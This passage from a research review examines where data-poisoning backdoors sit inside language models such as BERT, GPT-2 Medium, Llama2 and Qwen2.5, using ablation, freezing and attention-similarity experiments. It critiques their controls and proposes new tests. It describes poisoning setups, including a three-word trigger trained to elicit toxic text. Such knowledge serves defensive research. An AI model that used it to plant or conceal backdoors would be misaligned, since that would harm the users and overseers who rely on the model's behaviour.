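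In two further tests, Lyu and colleagues applied the loss in all layers, with a rare word as the trigger. ASR rose as the loss forced more attention onto the trigger, and the attack worked well once the randomly chosen heads gave the trigger more than 0.6 of their attention. Varying the number of chosen heads between 2 and 12 made little difference, so a backdoor apparently doesn't need any particular head. All of these tests show where extra training pressure helps an attack, which may not be where a backdoor forms without it.

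#### Heads that become alike

A trigger that spans a whole sentence can spread attention over many tokens, so the weight on any one of them may look normal. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (November 2025) uses a measure that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It records how the generated tokens attend to the prompt in each head of a backdoored Llama2 model, then calculates the cosine similarity between pairs of heads.

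Triggered inputs made the heads more alike. The table gives the 99th percentile of pairwise similarity.

| Attack | Clean inputs | Triggered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 0.9149 | 0.9921 |
| Syntax | 0.8854 | 0.9717 |
| Multi-part trigger | 0.9298 | 0.9954 |

The paper attributes the rise in similarity to many heads focusing on the same simple cue, whereas ordinary text gives them different cues. That is plausible, but the measurements lack a control. A trigger changes the prompt and usually the generated text, and either change could alter the similarity. Running the same triggered inputs through an unpoisoned Llama2 would show how much of the rise comes from the backdoor. Even with that control, the measure would identify heads that respond to the trigger together, whether or not poisoning had changed their weights.

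### Disabling parts of GPT-2 Medium

Ablation tests whether a backdoor depends on a component. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (February 2023), Lamparth and Reuel applied it to GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters. They fine-tuned the model on paragraphs from books. They poisoned 3% of the paragraphs by inserting a three-word phrase, such as "albert and james", and replacing a later sentence with a highly toxic one, to train the model to write toxic text after the phrase.

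Their ASR, the average probability of toxicity that a separate classifier assigns to the model's output, was 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. This backdoor is weak compared with the near-perfect ones in the classification experiments, and a stronger one might use the network differently.

They then used mean ablation, replacing a component's output with its average over normal and toxic texts without the trigger. The component still adds a typical vector, but its output no longer depends on the trigger. The table gives the ASR after ablating one component at a time.

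| Layer | Attention ablated | MLP ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Ablating either component of layer 1 stopped the model from writing coherent text, so those ablations give no evidence about the backdoor. After layer 1, the MLPs matter more than attention. Ablating the MLP in layer 3 cut ASR from 0.29 to 0.13, while ablating attention in any of layers 2 to 8 left ASR at 0.23 or higher. In layers 9 to 24, ablating any single component had no significant effect.

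Lamparth and Reuel concluded that early MLPs are the most important part of the mechanism, but the MLP in layer 6 mattered as much as the one in layer 3, while the one in layer 5 had no effect. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together gave an ASR of 0.12, hardly lower than ablating layer 3 alone. If each had reduced ASR by the same proportion as when ablated alone, the result would have been about 0.07. The two MLPs probably contribute to the same step, and the remaining toxicity probably comes from elsewhere.

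Attention may also matter more than its small effect suggests. If several attention layers carry the same information, disabling one would change little. Several heads similarly contributed to the switch in the decoder that switches to French.

A lower ASR might also mean that the model is worse at writing toxic text in general. Ablating the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 lowered toxicity without the trigger from 0.03 to 0.01. Giving the ablated model toxic prompts would show whether it can still continue them.

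#### Putting the mechanism back

Ablation shows only that something is missing, so Lamparth and Reuel also tried to rebuild it. They collected the outputs of the two MLPs and found the main directions in which they vary. They then replaced each MLP with a simple linear map:

$$f(h)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}\sigma_i\,(a_i\cdot h)\,a_i$$

Here $h$ is the incoming vector, each $a_i$ is one of the main directions, and $\sigma_i$ sets its strength. With two directions per MLP, one choice of strengths raised ASR from 0.12 to 0.19, and another lowered it to 0.07. The directions somewhat influence the backdoor, but they recover less than half of what the ablation removed.

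Inserting the same kind of map into an unpoisoned GPT-2 Medium raised its ASR from 0.00 to 0.03. Also replacing 40% of the values in the trigger words' embeddings with those of a swear word raised it to 0.06. This was a good test of whether the two MLPs are enough to create a backdoor, and they created only a very weak one.

The evidence for MLPs is stronger in a toy GPT-2 with three layers and 338,000 parameters, which Lamparth and Reuel trained on strings of positive and negative words. The backdoored model was meant to switch from positive to negative words after the trigger. Ablating any one of the three MLPs removed the switch completely, but so did ablating attention in the first layer. In one version of the model, ablating attention in the third layer cut the share of negative words among the ten most likely words from 0.35 to 0.08.

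They also tried causal patching, which replaces a component's output with its output from a run without the trigger, rather than with an average. In the toy model, patching any attention or MLP component removed nearly all the effect. They judged the result inconclusive because the patches seemed to disrupt the whole model. The same doubt applies to any ablation reported without a check on normal behaviour.

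### Freezing parts during training

If the backdoor had to form in the early MLPs, freezing those MLPs during poisoned training should prevent it, and freezing later ones should do little. Lamparth and Reuel ran this test on GPT-2 Medium:

| Frozen during training | ASR | Toxicity without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| MLP in layer 2 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| MLP in layer 13 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
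| MLP in layer 16 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| MLP in layer 22 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Embeddings and MLPs in layers 2 and 3 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Freezing any one of the four MLPs roughly halved ASR. Ablating the MLP in layer 22 had no significant effect, yet freezing it weakened the backdoor slightly more than freezing the one in layer 2. This is evidence against a single fixed location for the backdoor. Lamparth and Reuel point out that freezing changes the whole course of training, so the best place for a backdoor may change as well.

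Chance is another possible explanation. One MLP contains only about 2.4% of the model's parameters, so it is surprising that freezing one would halve ASR regardless of depth. All five runs with frozen parts ended between 0.10 and 0.14, and only the unrestricted run reached 0.29. If that run happened to produce an unusually strong backdoor, freezing may have had much less effect than it seems. Repeating the unrestricted training with several seeds would settle this and take little compute.

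Freezing all the MLPs in the toy model weakened the backdoor without preventing it. Training took 50% longer, and the switch to negative words was 60% weaker. Lamparth and Reuel also found that the backdoor needed the attention heads even though the heads could keep their weights from before poisoning, so a backdoor can depend on a component that doesn't store it.

### Single heads in a later decoder

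Attention mattered much more in an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a decoder with about 7 billion parameters. *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) ablated one head at a time by making its attention uniform, so each position gave equal weight to itself and every earlier position. The head still passed information on but could no longer focus on the trigger.

The researchers first identified the critical layers, where ablation had the greatest effect, and then tested the attention heads in those layers. The original trigger was a phrase saying that the current year was 2024. They later trained the model on two new triggers as part of a defence.

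| Trigger | Average drop in ASR | Smallest drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| First new trigger | 53.59% | 38.2% | 60.2% |
| Second new trigger | 47.76% | 38.8% | 51.4% |
| Original, before adding the new triggers | 40.19% | 39.8% | 43.2% |
| Original, after adding them | 93.59% | 72.4% | 99.2% |

These drops can't be each head's share of the backdoor, because any three of them add up to more than 100%. The heads may all contribute to one fragile step, so that disturbing any of them disrupts it. Alternatively, these layers may be fragile for every task. Measuring clean accuracy after each ablation would distinguish these explanations.

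Adding the new triggers also moved the original trigger's critical layer from layer 18 to layer 4, the same critical layer as the new backdoors. A backdoor's location can therefore change with further training even when its trigger stays the same. But the defence was designed to produce something like this. It used an extra loss that pulled the new triggers' internal vectors together, and Lin and colleagues found that the new backdoors tended to overwrite the old one's output. The response they traced to layer 4 may therefore have differed slightly from the one they had traced to layer 18.

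### Why the locations differ

Part of the disagreement comes from differences between attacks. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* reports that an older defence, which resets a model's upper layers, is ineffective against LWP, which targets the early layers. When an attacker can choose where to store a backdoor, it makes little sense to search for a single location for all backdoors. In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker doesn't choose the location. The best evidence on BERT in that case is that restoring embedding rows did not remove a sentence trigger, which points to the encoder but doesn't identify a layer.

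The tasks differ as well. A BERT classifier has to bring information about the trigger to one position and choose a label. GPT-2 Medium had to recognise a three-word phrase and then write a toxic sentence, token by token. Early layers might matter more when the model has to combine several parts of a trigger. In the "uw" example, the two halves of the trigger interacted in BERT's first three layers, and the classification token attended to the result only from layer 7. GPT-2's early MLPs could be combining the words of "albert and james" in a similar way. This is a guess based on two different models and attacks, but comparing one-token and three-token triggers in the same model would test it.

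The methods also measure different things. Swapping or restoring rows shows which changed weights matter, ablation shows which parts the finished model uses, and freezing shows whether training can install the backdoor without changing the frozen weights. The toy model's attention heads would look important under ablation but not under freezing, because the backdoor needed them but the attack didn't have to change them.

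No experiment described here applies one attack and one localisation method to all four models. The table shows what researchers have tested on each.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa | DistilBERT | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping embeddings and encoder | POR, sentence-embedding attack | None | None | None |
| Measuring attention to the trigger | Rare word, POR, sentence-embedding attack | None | None | None |
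| Forcing attention in one layer | Rare word, EP, generated sentence | None | None | None |
| Ablating components | Rare word, syntax (layers 1 to 5) | None | None | Three-word phrase (Medium) |
| Freezing single MLPs | None | None | None | Three-word phrase (Medium) |
| Training only the embeddings, as part of a defence | All four standard triggers | Fixed sentence, syntax | None | Fixed sentence, syntax |

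Backdoor Token Unlearning comes closest to a common test of the models. After the defence, the fixed-sentence trigger had an ASR of 5.5% on BERT, 19.7% on RoBERTa and 25.8% on GPT-2. The defence may have missed some of the trigger's rows in RoBERTa and GPT-2, because byte-level BPE can give one word two rows. The backdoor may also have been harder to remove from these two models for other reasons, or they may misclassify more inputs as the target label even without a backdoor. Jiang and colleagues give no ASR for either model before the defence or without poisoning, so it is unclear which of these explains the higher ASRs.

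Swapping one layer at a time would be a practical way to compare all four models. An experimenter would fine-tune each model twice from the same pre-trained weights, with the same seed and order of examples, but poison the data in only one run. They would then swap the embedding tables and each layer in turn between the two versions, measuring ASR and clean accuracy after each swap. The versions should be similar enough for the hybrids to work, as Shen and colleagues' hybrids did on clean text. A BERT with an EP backdoor would provide a check, because only swapping the embedding tables should move its backdoor. DistilBERT, with half as many layers as BERT, would be especially informative. If BERT's backdoor depended mostly on layer 8, the experiment could show whether DistilBERT's depends on layer 4, at the same relative depth, or on layer 2, at the same distance from the classifier.
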